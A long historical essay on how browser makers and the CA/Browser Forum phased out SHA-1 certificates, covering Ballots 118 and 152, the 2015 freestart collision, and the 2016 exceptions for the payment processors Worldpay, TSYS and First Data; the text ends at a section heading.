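Chrome's warnings also depended on the deadlines. Google took the two dates in its schedule from Microsoft, and a yellow triangle on a certificate valid until 2017 made sense only because browsers were going to refuse it that year. Without a common end date, CAs could have told customers that Chrome was too strict and that other browsers worked fine.

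By November 2016, only 2.5% of the certificates found online still used SHA-1, according to *SHA-1 Deprecation 2017*, a guide the CA AffirmTrust wrote for its customers. AffirmTrust attributed the fall to the whole programme of deadlines, which seems right for the last part of the fall. The rules had forbidden CAs to issue new SHA-1 certificates for ten months, so even site owners willing to accept Chrome's yellow warning triangle could no longer properly buy a new SHA-1 certificate.

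## The CA/Browser Forum's ban and the attempt to extend it

When Google published Chrome's schedule in September 2014, Microsoft had already barred CAs from issuing SHA-1 certificates after 2015, but the Forum's Baseline Requirements still set no end date for SHA-1. Members had been arguing over one since February.

In March, Ben Wilson of DigiCert had posted a new draft to the CA/Browser Forum's mailing list. From January 2015, it limited SHA-1 certificates to 15 months, and from January 2016 it required stronger hash functions. A CA could waive both rules for a customer whose system would fail without SHA-1, had no known security risks and would cost a lot to patch or replace. The CA only had to document that these conditions were met, so the company selling the certificate would have decided whether the exception applied.

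Bruce Morton of Entrust objected that every SHA-1 certificate signed after 2015 would break Microsoft's policy and give attackers another signature to exploit. He preferred to sell 39-month certificates until the last day of 2015 and none after that, so the last would expire in March 2019. Tom Albertson of Microsoft answered that his company was trying very hard to have no valid SHA-1 certificates left when Windows stopped accepting them. Dean Coclin of Symantec asked why that mattered to Microsoft. He wrote that some software other than browsers would need SHA-1 after 2016, and that Windows would ignore those certificates anyway.

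Eddy Nigg of StartCom, another CA, wanted one exact date that bound everybody, and Ryan Sleevi of Google agreed. Sleevi wrote that a CA that had to serve an old system should break the rule and let its auditor record the breach, so that browser makers would learn of it. He expected them to press the CA to stop, but not to remove it at once.

### What Ballot 118 banned

On 2 October 2014 Kelvin Yiu of Microsoft proposed Ballot 118, which no longer included the exception for old systems. Sleevi endorsed it, as did Kirk Hall of Trend Micro, who had argued with Sleevi over Chrome's warnings a few weeks before. The sponsors explained in one sentence that several software makers had announced the end of SHA-1 in their products, and did not mention collisions.

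| What the CA wants to sign | Rule | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A new SHA-1 certificate for a website | Must not | From 1 January 2016 |
| A new SHA-1 subordinate CA certificate | Must not | From 1 January 2016 |
| A SHA-1 website certificate that expires after 1 January 2017 | Should not | From 16 January 2015 |
| A SHA-256 website certificate below a SHA-1 subordinate CA certificate | Should not | None given |
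| A SHA-1 certificate for checking revocation responses | May | Until 1 January 2017 |
| Root certificates and cross certificates | Exempt | None given |

When a browser asks a CA whether it has cancelled a certificate, the CA sends a signed answer called a revocation response. Software checks that response with a certificate the CA issues for this purpose, and CAs could keep signing these certificates with SHA-1 for an extra year.

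The exemption for roots did not weaken security, since browsers trust a root because it is on their list. In a cross certificate, an established CA signs another CA's key so that older software that lists only the established CA accepts both. A browser may follow a chain through that signature, so the signature's hash function matters. The danger was still small, because a forger needs a CA to sign text the forger has prepared, and CAs issue cross certificates to one another rather than to anyone who orders online. The Forum dealt with the remaining cases in later ballots, the last of them in January 2026 (Dickson, 2026, *Voting Period Begins*).

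Voting closed on 16 October. According to the CA/Browser Forum, 23 CAs and four browser makers (Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Opera) voted yes, and Apple did not vote. The Japanese CA SECOM cast the only no vote, which Hisashi Kamo explained on the Forum's mailing list. Only half of Japan's mobile phones had the root certificates needed for SHA-2, he wrote, and the rest could not combine an old SHA-1 root with a SHA-2 website certificate. As a result, he wrote, half of the people who shopped by phone would lose their connection to the shops. He said he opposed the ballot on behalf of content providers and phone carriers. Nobody disputed his figure in the vote. The ballot would have passed with yes votes from 16 of the 24 CAs. *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC097* (Zacharopoulos, 2026) lists SECOM as voting yes on the 2026 ballot.

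### "Must not" and "should not"

In technical standards, "must not" is a prohibition and "should not" is a strong recommendation. A week into the review, Doug Beattie of GlobalSign asked on the CA/Browser Forum's list whether the sponsors meant only to advise CAs against issuing SHA-1 certificates valid into 2017. He had understood that CAs would have to comply.

Yiu replied on the CA/Browser Forum's list that Microsoft's policy made both pieces of advice prohibitions. As he remembered it, Wilson had softened the rule on expiry dates because some CAs might need more time. Yiu had no such explanation for the rule on SHA-1 subordinate certificates. The wording did not change, so a CA could follow the Forum's rules and still violate the policy of Microsoft, which had proposed the ballot.

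Netcraft's *One million SSL certificates still using “insecure” SHA-1 algorithm* (2015) reported that more than 120,000 of the SHA-1 certificates in use on the web in October 2015 had been issued that year, and that 3,900 of these were valid past the start of 2017. About 97% of the new certificates therefore respected the recommended limit, although Chrome's red line also gave customers a reason to avoid longer certificates. One exception was Deloitte's certificate, issued by the CA A-Trust in February 2015 and valid until 2020. Several CAs ignored the advice on subordinate certificates, including Entrust and StartCom, even though StartCom's representative had asked for a date that would bind all CAs.

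Older certificates were a bigger problem. About 256,000 SHA-1 certificates ran past the start of 2017, roughly as many as in February 2014. Only 3,900 of those in use had been issued in 2015, so almost all the rest must have been older. The warnings and the Forum's advice had stopped most new sales of such certificates but had not persuaded owners to replace the ones they had.

### Did the browsers need a ballot?

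Gervase Markham of Mozilla raised this on the CA/Browser Forum's list the day after Yiu's proposal. He wrote that a website normally shows every visitor the same certificate, which has to work in new browsers. If new browsers penalise SHA-1, he argued, a Forum ban is "basically the same thing" as a browser ban.

He saw one exception, a server that could recognise an old browser and send it a different certificate. People using early versions of Windows XP could not reach Mozilla's download site if it used SHA-256. With such a server, Mozilla could send them a SHA-1 certificate if a CA was still allowed to issue one.

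Sleevi replied on the CA/Browser Forum's mailing list that Microsoft's policy, which Chrome had also adopted, already made the ban a "defacto requirement". In his view, the ballot "just memorializes this" and lets auditors check it. Having been through this with MD5, he also thought Markham's scheme would fail in practice. He expected site owners to set up their servers wrongly, so that new browsers would receive newly issued SHA-1 certificates. If that happened often enough, browser makers could not penalize those certificates and would have to postpone the 2016 date.

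Markham then asked on the CA/Browser Forum's list whether a CA could issue SHA-1 certificates from a root that browser makers had dropped but old browsers still trusted. Mozilla voted for the ballot anyway. Markham's point was correct for websites that ordinary people visit with current browsers, but it also implied that the Forum's rule would matter for everything else, which was the source of most of the pressure in 2015.

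### October 2015

On 2 October 2015, exactly a year after Yiu's motion and 13 weeks before the ban, Rick Andrews of Symantec asked the Forum in *Ballot 152* (Andrews, 2015) to allow SHA-1 website certificates to be issued for another year, provided that they all expired by the end of 2016. Morton of Entrust, Hall of Trend Micro and Jody Cloutier of Microsoft endorsed the ballot.

Andrews wrote that nearly all customers could meet the deadline, except for a very small number of very large companies that had thousands of certificates to replace and froze changes to their systems at the end of the year. He added that these companies accepted the risk. But a forged certificate can name any site, so the risk extended to sites that had not accepted it. The motion also would have let any CA keep selling SHA-1 certificates to any customer during the extra year, not only to the companies he described.

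He admitted that the extension would give attackers more time to find a collision, and offered two protections. The Baseline Requirements already called for CAs to put unpredictable data in certificates, usually in the serial number. The motion also required CAs to sign the new certificates with a subordinate key that could not authorise further CAs. The team behind the 2008 forgery had recommended both kinds of measure for MD5, but only as stopgaps.

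Microsoft's support was odd, because the ballot would have allowed what Microsoft's own root programme was about to forbid. Microsoft had presumably heard from the same kind of customer as Symantec. Three days later Jeremy Rowley of DigiCert asked whether the members should have discussed the motion first. Sleevi replied that the bylaws did not require it. On 6 October Coclin (2015), in *Ballot 152*, put the motion on the agenda of that week's meeting.

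### The collision inside SHA-1

Members were meeting in Istanbul when news arrived of a new attack. Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin (2015), in *Freestart collision for full SHA-1*, had found a collision for the compression function, the part of SHA-1 that does the mixing. SHA-1 works through its input block by block, as MD5 does, and the compression function h combines each block with the current state in 80 steps to give the next state. The starting state, called IV, is a constant written into the standard, so an ordinary collision has to begin from it. In a freestart collision the attacker may choose the starting states as well as the blocks:

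h(IV, M) = h(IV′, M′)

This helps because the steps can run backwards. An attacker can choose convenient values in the middle of the 80 steps and calculate back to the starting state they imply. Real software always starts from the constant, so nobody could use the pair to forge a certificate. But cryptographers trust hash functions of this design mainly because of a proof that they resist collisions as long as their compression functions do, and SHA-1's compression function no longer did.

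The search took 10 days on 64 gaming graphics cards and about 2^57.5 runs of the compression function. Stevens and colleagues estimated that renting the same capacity from Amazon would cost about 2,000 dollars. They also estimated that finding an ordinary SHA-1 collision would take 49 to 78 days on 512 cards, based on the card speed they had measured and the best known method, which Stevens had published in 2013.

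They based the price on Amazon's rate of about 50 cents an hour for a machine with four comparable cards. Running 512 cards for 49 days takes about 600,000 card-hours and costs about 75,000 dollars. Running them for 78 days costs about 120,000 dollars.

Until then, people had relied on an estimate that the security writer Bruce Schneier published in 2012, using calculations by Jesse Walker. It started from 2^61 computations on ordinary processors and assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper at the usual pace. It projected that a collision would cost about 700,000 dollars in 2015, 173,000 in 2018 and 43,000 in 2021. Schneier thought criminals could afford the 2018 price, and according to Stevens and colleagues the industry had chosen January 2017 to stay a year ahead of that. Schneier's estimate implied that the price would fall to between 75,000 and 120,000 dollars in late 2018 or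 2019. Graphics cards had made that price possible three to four years earlier, which eliminated the safety margin.

Those prices are for the weaker kind of collision. A forger needs a chosen-prefix collision, which by the 2012 figures would take 2^77.1 computations, about 70,000 times as many as the weaker kind. At the same rate per computation, it would have cost several billion dollars. Stevens and colleagues acknowledged that this attack was still much more expensive, but they argued that, given what had happened with MD5, nobody should wait for it to become practical. They urged the Forum "strongly and urgently" to reject the extension.

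### Symantec withdraws

On 8 October Rob Stradling of the CA Comodo posted the researchers' recommendation to the Forum's list and asked, "Is Ballot 152 dead yet?" Erwann Abalea of the CA OpenTrust replied within minutes (Abalea, 2015, *The Shappening*). He expected some people to argue that a safety margin remained, because the researchers had chosen the starting state for their attack and a chosen-prefix collision was harder. The industry had taken at least seven years to drop MD5 after the first public collision, he wrote, and should do better this time.

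On 12 October, when the review period ended under the corrected timetable and voting was due to begin, Andrews announced in one line that Symantec and the endorsers were withdrawing the ballot. He gave no reason, but Netcraft and the press attributed the withdrawal to the new estimates. That is very likely, since the answer came four days after Stradling's question.

The ballot might have failed anyway. It needed more than half of the browser makers' votes, and Microsoft was the only browser maker known to support it. On 20 October, Molland (2015) wrote in *Ballot 152* that Opera would vote against any extension. Sleevi also argued against one, and Markham was "not sad" to see the ballot go. All three wrote this after the research had come out, so they might have voted differently on 2 October.

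Markham (2015), in *Ballot 152*, wanted to keep one part of the motion, a firm ban on SHA-1 certificates valid past the start of 2017. He wrote that browsers would refuse these certificates anyway, but that with a ban, fewer website owners would be surprised when they did. Geoff Keating of Apple pointed out that CAs could not issue any SHA-1 certificates from January 2016, so a ban starting then would be pointless. Barnes (2015), in *Ballot 152*, suggested turning the existing advice into a prohibition instead. A day later Markham dropped the idea because it would have applied for barely two months.

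### The companies and the public

On 19 October Coclin told the list that he was hearing more and more from customers in government and among the 50 largest companies in the United States. They asked why a new SHA-1 certificate was worse than an old one with the same expiry date. They also had large installations that involved no browser, and some needed new hardware before they could use SHA-256.

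Sleevi (2015), in *Ballot 152*, cited the 2008 attack on RapidSSL, which had needed a newly signed certificate. He said random serial numbers could not be relied on for protection, because a number of CAs were not following the rule to use them. On software other than browsers, he said that an exception made for one group tends to spread. Makers of programming tools keep accepting SHA-1 for companies that need it, which exposes everyone who uses those tools.

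Markham asked the companies' representatives whether they also wanted browser makers to change their software. Coclin answered that, as far as he had heard, nobody did, so Firefox could keep rejecting the certificates. Markham then wondered whether there was any difference between a CA that withdrew a root from the browsers' lists and issued SHA-1 certificates from it, and a CA that kept its root on the lists and issued SHA-1 certificates that browsers rejected.

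Sigbjørn Vik of Opera explained in *Ballot 152* (Vik, 2015) that a forger could backdate a forged CA certificate to 2015, and browsers would accept it until 2017. People with old browsers would have no protection. This is a good argument, and it means that in 2016 the ban on issuance protected browser users in a way the browsers' own checks could not. Withdrawing a root was safer, but Coclin doubted that many CAs had one to spare.

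Eric Mill also wrote a message and invited members to repost it to the list. In *Ballot 152*, he argued that the large companies had a clear voice in the Forum through the CAs that sold to them, while the public had no comparable voice. At worst, companies that lost confidence in the Forum would stop using public certificates for private systems, which he thought would leave the web better off. He expected slower but much more far-reaching damage if the public, the press and governments lost confidence. He called the ballot a test of whether widely spread interests count as much as concentrated ones.

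I think Mill understated what the companies stood to lose. A year later, in a Mozilla discussion, Phillip Hallam-Baker recalled a talk about the removal of the CA DigiNotar from browsers' trust lists. The speaker said the removal had halted the port of Amsterdam and left meat rotting on the quays. The story is second-hand, but public certificates were plainly in use in places nobody at the Forum knew about. Mill was right about the imbalance, however. Coclin could pass on a Fortune 50 company's worries within a day, while nobody had the job of representing people who might encounter a forged certificate.

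### An earlier cut-off

On the day of that exchange, Kathleen Wilson (2015) announced in *Update to phasing out SHA-1 Certs* that Mozilla was considering an earlier cutoff, with Firefox refusing every SHA-1 certificate from 1 July 2016. Microsoft was soon considering June. Google joined them, according to CIO's *Google joins Mozilla, Microsoft in pushing for early SHA-1 crypto cutoff*. In August 2014 Sleevi had tied Google's plan to the 2017 date "barring cryptographic advances", and such an advance had since occurred.

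Andrews wrote that an earlier date would create chaos for companies that had counted on having all of 2016. He asked browser makers to at least agree on one date. Morton repeated his argument against Chrome's warnings, that little danger would remain once CAs stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates in January.

Richard Barnes of Mozilla said the decision would depend on how quickly SHA-1 disappeared. SHA-1 accounted for about 10% of the certificate checks in Firefox. Among people testing the next version, the share fell from 10.7% to 8.2% during October. In January 2016 Mozilla had to suspend Firefox's block on new SHA-1 certificates because some devices that inspect a company's traffic were still producing them. Barnes called this a temporary setback. He now expected to end support for SHA-1 together with the other browsers around the end of the year, which was roughly the original date.

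### How much the Forum decided

Microsoft set the dates in 2013, and Google and Mozilla adopted them before the Forum voted. The Forum could not have made a browser accept SHA-1 for longer, and CAs had to follow its rules only because browser makers required it.

Within those dates, members decided several things that browser makers had left open or would have decided differently. They turned two of Microsoft's prohibitions into advice, exempted cross certificates, and dropped the exception for old systems that Wilson had drafted. Browser makers sometimes followed these decisions. In October 2015, for example, Mozilla cited the Forum's extra year for revocation responses when it explained why Firefox would not show an error for them.

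Mozilla also depended on the Forum for the ban itself. Markham (2016), in *Implementing a SHA-1 ban via Mozilla policy*, noted that Mozilla's own policy still allowed SHA-1 until an attack on certificates was imminent, and that Mozilla had never told CAs that one was imminent. CAs in its programme had to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates only because Mozilla required them to follow the Baseline Requirements, which cover website certificates but not, for example, e-mail certificates. In the same discussion, Beattie disclosed that GlobalSign had created new SHA-1 subordinate CAs in 2016, after the ban, for e-mail and for identifying users. GlobalSign had not added technical restrictions limiting them to those purposes because it feared that older software would fail. It did not intend to issue website certificates from them, so it believed that it had broken no rule.

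## Requests to keep SHA-1 for old phones and payment terminals

Symantec's attempt to get every CA another year to issue SHA-1 certificates failed in October 2015. Over the next twelve months, companies made narrower requests, one for people with old phones and computers and the rest for card terminals in shops. None of this equipment could check a SHA-256 signature, and the people who would lose service had not chosen the hash function.

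### A second certificate for old browsers

On 9 December 2015, three weeks before the ban, CloudFlare's *SHA-1 Deprecation* (2015) reported that at least 98.31% of the browsers tested on its network could handle SHA-256. CloudFlare counted more than 2.2 billion visitors a month, so the other 1.69% came to about 37 million people. Many had Windows XP without Service Pack 3 or an Android phone from before about 2011.

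SHA-256 failed in 6.08% of browsers in China, 5.39% in Cameroon and 5.25% in Yemen, but only 0.74% in the United States. CloudFlare said the 25 worst-affected countries were largely the poorest, most repressive and most war-torn in the world. Facebook put the worldwide share higher, at 3 to 7% of browsers, according to CIO's *SHA-1 cutoff could block millions of users from encrypted websites*.

Both companies could already send different certificates to old and new browsers. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, its first message lists the cryptographic methods it supports. The server can use that list to estimate the browser's age, then send a SHA-1 certificate to an old Android phone and a SHA-256 certificate to a current version of Firefox. Alex Stamos, Facebook's security chief, said this choice relied on a "guess" about the browser, SecurityWeek reported.

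In 2014, Gervase Markham of Mozilla imagined a server that would send SHA-1 certificates only to old browsers, and Ryan Sleevi of Google replied that site owners would set it up wrongly. CloudFlare later built one, which Mozilla helped test, and switched it on for all its paying customers. It also searched the 100,000 most popular sites for others doing the same and listed 37, of which 15 belonged to Alibaba or Facebook. The SHA-1 certificate had expired on nine of the 37, so old browsers would have shown an error anyway. The list suggests that few owners outside the largest companies maintained a second certificate.

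The companies could keep this going only as long as their existing SHA-1 certificates lasted. They therefore asked the Forum for a new class, "Legacy Validated" or LV certificates. Neither company was a member, so Jeremy Rowley of DigiCert presented the draft for them on 18 December (Rowley (2015), in *LV Certificates*). Doug Beattie of GlobalSign summarised its terms for the list (Beattie (2015), in *LV Certificates*):

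- The certificate expires by 31 March 2019 and has at least 20 random bits in its serial number.
- The CA checks the identity of the organisation as well as its control of the site.
- The CA signs it with a subordinate key used only for LV certificates.
- The site must also have a SHA-256 certificate, and may show the LV one only to browsers that it believes may not support SHA-256.

Site owners also had to stop using LV certificates if someone found a way to make a modern browser accept them and nobody could fix it. Twitter's *Sunsetting SHA-1* backed the plan because ordinary devices would still move to SHA-256.

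For the owner of an old phone, the case for keeping SHA-1 was strong. Without a certificate the phone could read, that person got an error page or, if the site allowed it, an unencrypted connection that others on the same network could read. Forging a SHA-1 certificate would have cost billions of dollars, by estimates at the time, so a SHA-1 connection was far safer for this user than an unencrypted one.

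Everybody else bore the risk, because a forged certificate would work in any browser that still accepted SHA-1, and in early 2016 nearly all of them did. A forger doesn't need the honest site's server, so rules about which visitors see which certificate don't stop forgery. Only the random bits in the serial number and the separate subordinate key offered any protection. Twenty random bits allow about a million serial numbers, and the forger has to guess the right one in advance.

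A separate key for LV certificates would have let browsers block forgeries. A forger copies the signature from a real LV certificate, so he can't change which key it was made with, and a browser that refused everything signed with the LV key would refuse his forgery too. This would have protected people with new browsers, provided that browser makers shipped the block, and left people with old ones exposed. Beattie saw no point in the separate key because anyone could recognise an LV certificate from its date and hash function, but a forger can choose the date, as the team behind the 2008 attack had shown.

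### Why the Forum did not adopt it

Beattie's stronger objection was that nothing in the draft punished a site that showed its LV certificate to everyone. Eric Mill, who had opposed Symantec's extension on the public's behalf, made a similar point about the rule that a site must "reasonably" believe a browser to be old (Mill (2015), in *LV Certificates*). CAs undergo outside audits, but the Forum would have relied on the word of the CAs' customers. Facebook and CloudFlare had published, or promised to publish, the code that chose between certificates, but Mill pointed out that nobody could tell whether their servers ran the published code (Mill (2015), in *Concerns with the proposal for LV certificates*).

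Members also wanted better figures. The draft claimed that 2 to 7% of browsers could not use SHA-256 sites, and Peter Bowen of Amazon asked which ones. Mill said this mattered because some failures might come from antivirus programs or company devices between a modern browser and the site, and their owners were not the people in war zones whom the draft described.

Erwann Abalea of OpenTrust listed other weaknesses of such old software, including ciphers with 40-bit keys, and asked, "Is this serious?" (Abalea (2015), in *LV Certificates*). Because of these weaknesses, LV certificates would not have made these users safe from a capable attacker, though that doesn't mean they would have been better off with no encryption.

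Phillip Hallam-Baker of Comodo thought the original schedule was an overreaction but opposed changing it. He wrote that many customers had paid to switch and that the Forum should reverse a public decision only for a very good reason that nobody had known at the time (Hallam-Baker (2015), in *LV Certificates*). CloudFlare's country figures were new, but the Forum had known about old Windows XP machines since 2011.

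Two members proposed other ways to help. Sigbjørn Vik of Opera offered Opera Mini, a small browser that works regardless of which hash functions the phone supports. Mill suggested that, before the year ended, the companies buy SHA-1 certificates lasting up to 39 months, so that the burden would fall on them rather than on the whole web. However, Windows would have rejected these certificates from 2017.

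The ban took effect on 1 January 2016 without an exception for LV certificates. Some CAs withdrew old roots from the browsers' lists and kept signing with SHA-1 under them for devices that never receive updates. In 2016 a user reported two new SHA-1 certificates for CloudFlare from a Comodo CA with "Legacy" in its name (Kurt, in *cloudflare sha1 certificates in 2016*). The first person to reply asked whether the certificates led to Comodo roots that Firefox had just removed. If they did, CloudFlare had got much of what it wanted without a vote and without putting current browsers at risk.

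### Worldpay's missed renewal

Not all card terminals could use that route. In February 2016 Worldpay, which processes card payments for shops, told browser makers through Symantec that it needed nine SHA-1 certificates by 28 February. Markham (2016) put the request to Mozilla's public mailing list on 23 February, five days before the deadline, in *Proposed limited exception to SHA-1 issuance*.

The nine certificates were for Worldpay's own servers. A terminal connects to one of these servers over the Internet and, like a browser, checks the server's certificate against a list of trusted roots. More than 200,000 terminals used these servers. About 90% of them trusted a root that was no longer on the browsers' lists, so Worldpay could have given them a SHA-1 certificate from that root, which no browser would accept. The rest, which Markham first put at more than 10,000 terminals and later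 at 20,000, did not trust that root.

Most of Worldpay had prepared for the deadline, but one part of the business had failed to renew its certificates in December. Kirk Hall of Trend Micro pointed out that if Worldpay had ordered a few weeks earlier, it could have had certificates valid for all of 2016, with no special conditions.

Several members of the list looked for a way to avoid an exception. Rob Stradling of Comodo asked whether the terminals checked if a certificate had expired. If they did not, Worldpay could keep using the certificates it had. He also suggested that the terminals might accept MD5, which browsers no longer accepted. Dean Coclin of Symantec answered that the payment industry's security rules prohibited MD5 and that there was no time to test the other ideas on so many kinds of terminal. Tim Hollebeek added that vendors could reach perhaps a quarter of modern terminals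 remotely and generally none of the older ones.

Andrew Ayer thought Mozilla should refuse Worldpay's request because he expected other companies to ask for the same treatment and stop taking deadlines seriously. He wrote that Worldpay had revenue of 3.6 billion pounds in 2014 and could send its merchants hand-operated card imprinters by overnight post. Mill wanted Worldpay to buy the affected shops new terminals. Markham replied that a refusal would hurt Worldpay less than it would hurt the merchants, who would be unable to take card payments. When Mill asked whether the merchants were small shops or large ones, Markham said their size should not affect the decision and quoted Leviticus on favouring neither the poor nor the great.

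On 24 February Richard Barnes announced that Mozilla would let Symantec issue SHA-1 certificates for seven named servers, valid for at most 90 days and not past the end of 2016. Symantec had to record them in public Certificate Transparency logs, announce them on two mailing lists and put at least 80 random bits in each serial number. Its auditor had to confirm that it had issued no other SHA-1 certificates. Any renewal needed two weeks' public notice.

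Of these conditions, only the eighty random bits, which Charles Reiss had proposed, made forgery harder, because they leave an attacker no realistic chance of preparing a collision. Logging a certificate, or adding it to Firefox's list of blocked certificates, does not expose a colliding forgery with a different serial number, as Ayer and Reiss both pointed out. Barnes also relied on the customer's identity, because a forger has to supply the harmless certificate's contents, and Worldpay had no reason to attack anyone. The short lifetime and public notice were meant to keep Worldpay moving away from SHA-1 and to let outsiders count the exceptions.

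Symantec issued seven certificates on 26 February, and Mozilla had added them to Firefox's block list by 1 March. Mozilla said publicly that its permission applied only to its own root programme and that others might still treat the certificates as a breach of the rules.

### Why a private network used a public CA

Peter Gutmann, a security researcher at the University of Auckland, asked in the Worldpay thread why the company bought certificates from a public CA when only its own terminals connected to its servers. If Worldpay had signed its own certificates, it could have used SHA-1 for as long as it liked.

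Markham replied that someone had probably made the mistake 15 or 20 years earlier, and that no CA would recommend it now. Coclin said that the terminals' developers knew their devices had to reach a web server and that CAs sold certificates for web servers. They copied some public roots into the devices, mostly without telling the CAs. A private system would also have been awkward to run, because the terminals came from many manufacturers that did not necessarily trust one another. Another participant said simply that the customer saw two quotes and the public CA was cheaper.

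The choice also weakened the terminals' security. Gutmann asked whether the terminals would trust any certificate from the same CA. He recalled that a contractor had got into US government infrastructure with a certificate that cost about $20, because the system trusted everything the public CA signed.

He concluded that Worldpay was now "held hostage" to rules written for browsers. That seems right. Mozilla has no authority over card terminals, but it could set terms for Worldpay because Worldpay's certificates came from a CA that needed to remain trusted in Firefox.

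### The written procedure and TSYS

Browser makers did not want to negotiate every case in five days. After a Forum meeting in Bilbao in May, where members heard that payment companies still needed SHA-1, Google proposed a written procedure for exceptions (Whalley 2016, *Proposal of a SHA-1 exception procedure*). A CA had to apply on a set form that included the details needed to judge the risk, and approval was not guaranteed.

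The main change was that browser makers and outside experts examined each certificate before the CA signed it. The CA published the complete unsigned contents for at least ten days. Lamb (2016) explained in *TSYS Application for SHA-1 Issuance* that this let others comment on the contents before the risk arose.

Experts could examine the contents with a tool by Marc Stevens, who had worked on the 2008 forgery. The tool tests whether a single file could be one half of a colliding pair. The known attacks on SHA-1 use a limited set of patterns for the differences between the two inputs. For each block of the file and each pattern, the tool works out what the partner block would have been, then checks whether the two blocks would lead SHA-1 to the same state. An ordinary file almost never produces a match. An attack built on an unknown pattern could still go undetected, but its makers would have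 needed to be well ahead of published research.

TSYS, another payment processor, was the first to use the procedure. It wrote in its *SHA-1 Exception Request to CA/Browser Forum c/o Symantec* (2016) that the change affected nearly 220 software vendors and resellers, whose products connected shops' systems to its payment service. The Forum received the application in mid-July, and TSYS needed the certificates by July 31. Markham complained in *Application for SHA-1 Issuance* (2016) that browser makers had warned against short notice after the Worldpay case, and that this looked like "being bounced into saying Yes".

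Coclin blamed the procedure for the delay. Google published the draft on 3 June, a call with the industry followed on the 23rd, and TSYS began writing its application only after that (Coclin (2016), in *Application for SHA-1 Issuance*). This explains the delay in June and July but not in the two years before. A questioner in the same discussion noted that, according to TSYS's own timeline, Symantec had told TSYS about the change in April 2014, and TSYS had apparently not started planning until January 2015.

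The first trial of the procedure also went wrong at Symantec. The company admitted in *Certificate Incident* (2016) that on 12 July its staff signed eight certificates they were supposed to leave unsigned. Symantec revoked the certificates and said it had never released them.

Stevens (2016) ran his tool on the two sets of unsigned certificates that TSYS submitted, and each run took a fraction of a second. Andrew Whalley of Google had already run it on the first set and found no sign of a collision. According to Stradling, in *Application for SHA-1 Issuance*, Google and Mozilla also seemed to require "rigid construction", which means building the certificate by a fixed procedure so that the applicant cannot choose contents that hide a prepared block. Google and Microsoft approved the request on 29 July (Whalley 2016, *SHA-1 exception application status*).

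The procedure required certificates to expire by 31 December 2016, but TSYS's ran until 10 February 2017. TSYS had argued that the end of December was one of its busiest times. Ayer, who had opposed any exception for Worldpay, accepted the later date because the risk to the public arose when the CA signed the certificates. He would rather give TSYS a few extra weeks than have it apply again.

### First Data and the end of 2016

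That concession came up again within three months, when on 29 September Symantec applied on behalf of First Data, a much larger company. About 300,000 devices of more than 1,200 types depended on SHA-1 certificates from a single root, and First Data wanted the new certificates to last until 15 March 2017.

Markham asked hard questions about First Data's request (Markham 2016, *SHA-1 exception request*). First Data had said that outside vendors sold and maintained most of the devices, and it had no direct dealings with many of the merchants. Its final effort to reach them was due to start on 18 October, nine days before its certificates expired. Many of the devices turned out to be programs running on ordinary Windows or Linux computers, which Markham thought should not be hard to update.

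First Data also said it could identify each device's software from a number sent with every transaction, and could cut off any type found to be vulnerable (Coclin (2016), in *SHA-1 exception request*). Markham concluded from this that either First Data considered SHA-1 a small risk and had not tried very hard, or it would need up to eighteen months to deal with even a serious flaw in a terminal.

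His main objection was moral hazard, people's tendency to take less care when others will bear the consequences. Other processors had replaced their equipment or at least bought enough certificates in 2015 to last through 2016, and each extension put them at a disadvantage against companies that had done neither. Brian Smith, who had left Mozilla by then, had made the same complaint about Worldpay. He said Mozilla was punishing competitors who had spent money or turned away business to comply, while Symantec probably earned a good fee.

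On 13 October Mozilla approved the request but required First Data's certificates to expire by 31 December. Markham conceded that how long a certificate was valid did not directly affect the risk of forgery, and gave fairness and moral hazard among his reasons for the limit. Coclin protested that First Data deserved the same treatment as TSYS because its affected community was five times as large. First Data added that 31 December fell on the first weekend after Christmas, when shoppers return presents and use gift cards.

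| | Worldpay | TSYS | First Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request made public | 23 February 2016 | Mid-July 2016 | 29 September 2016 |
| Latest expiry | 90 days after issue | 10 February 2017 | 31 December 2016 |
| Collision check before signing | No | Yes | Yes |

First Data had a point about unequal treatment, because browser makers had given TSYS an extra six weeks for a reason that applied equally to First Data. But the exception for TSYS had become an argument for the next applicant, as Ayer had predicted in February. If Mozilla had accepted that argument, the next processor could have used it to ask for an extension until March.

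The new date caused another problem, because First Data's unsigned certificates still had the March date. Coclin asked Mozilla to reconsider, and Symantec then asked to issue the certificates unchanged, since they had already passed the collision check. Sleevi confirmed that altered certificates would need another ten days of examination (Sleevi (2016), in *SHA-1 exception request*). Symantec sent the corrected versions on 19 October, so a ten-day examination would have ended after the old certificates expired. Mozilla approved the corrected versions the next day because only the date had changed (Markham). This strictly weakened the check, since changing any byte changes the hash, but a small edit by the applicant would be an unlikely place to hide a collision, and rerunning Stevens's tool takes less than a second.

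### What the exceptions cost

No one has linked a forged certificate to any of these exceptions, and the direct danger was probably small. CAs issued few of these certificates, to known customers, and random serial numbers or a collision check made an attack even harder. CAs had sold far more SHA-1 certificates in the last weeks of 2015, without those safeguards.

The exceptions had other drawbacks. Worldpay's exception lost Mozilla some credibility with companies that had met the deadline. It is less clear whether it encouraged the later requests, because Markham already knew in February that other processors had the same problem. The procedure lost its fixed end date the first time it was used, for TSYS. First Data's exception took three weeks of argument, and the company's merchants had to be ready on one of the busiest weekends of the year.

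The deadline held for browsers. They did not visit the payment processors' servers, so browser makers could refuse SHA-1 on their own schedule without cutting off any terminals. In 2016, nobody could get a new SHA-1 certificate from a trusted root without asking in public, except from CAs that broke the rules.

Visa told vendors to stop selling payment terminals without SHA-256 support by 30 April 2017, sixteen months after CAs stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates. It set no date for shops to stop using terminals they had already bought. When Bowen pointed this out, Markham replied that NIST had advised in 2011 against making SHA-1 signatures after 2013. A payment processor could still run old terminals on SHA-1 after the last exception expired if it used a private root or one that browsers no longer trusted.

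## Certificates issued after the ban, and the removal of WoSign and StartCom

Payment processors that publicly requested SHA-1 certificates had to justify them. Other SHA-1 certificates came from CAs that broke the ban, some by mistake and some on purpose. Auditors examined each CA's work and could issue a "qualified" report, which browser makers might refuse to accept. Browsers could also reject any SHA-1 certificate with a start date in 2016 or later.

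But the CA itself writes the start date, as Sleevi had warned in 2014. A CA could sign a SHA-1 certificate in March 2016 and date it December 2015, and browsers would accept it.

### SHA-1 certificates in the public logs

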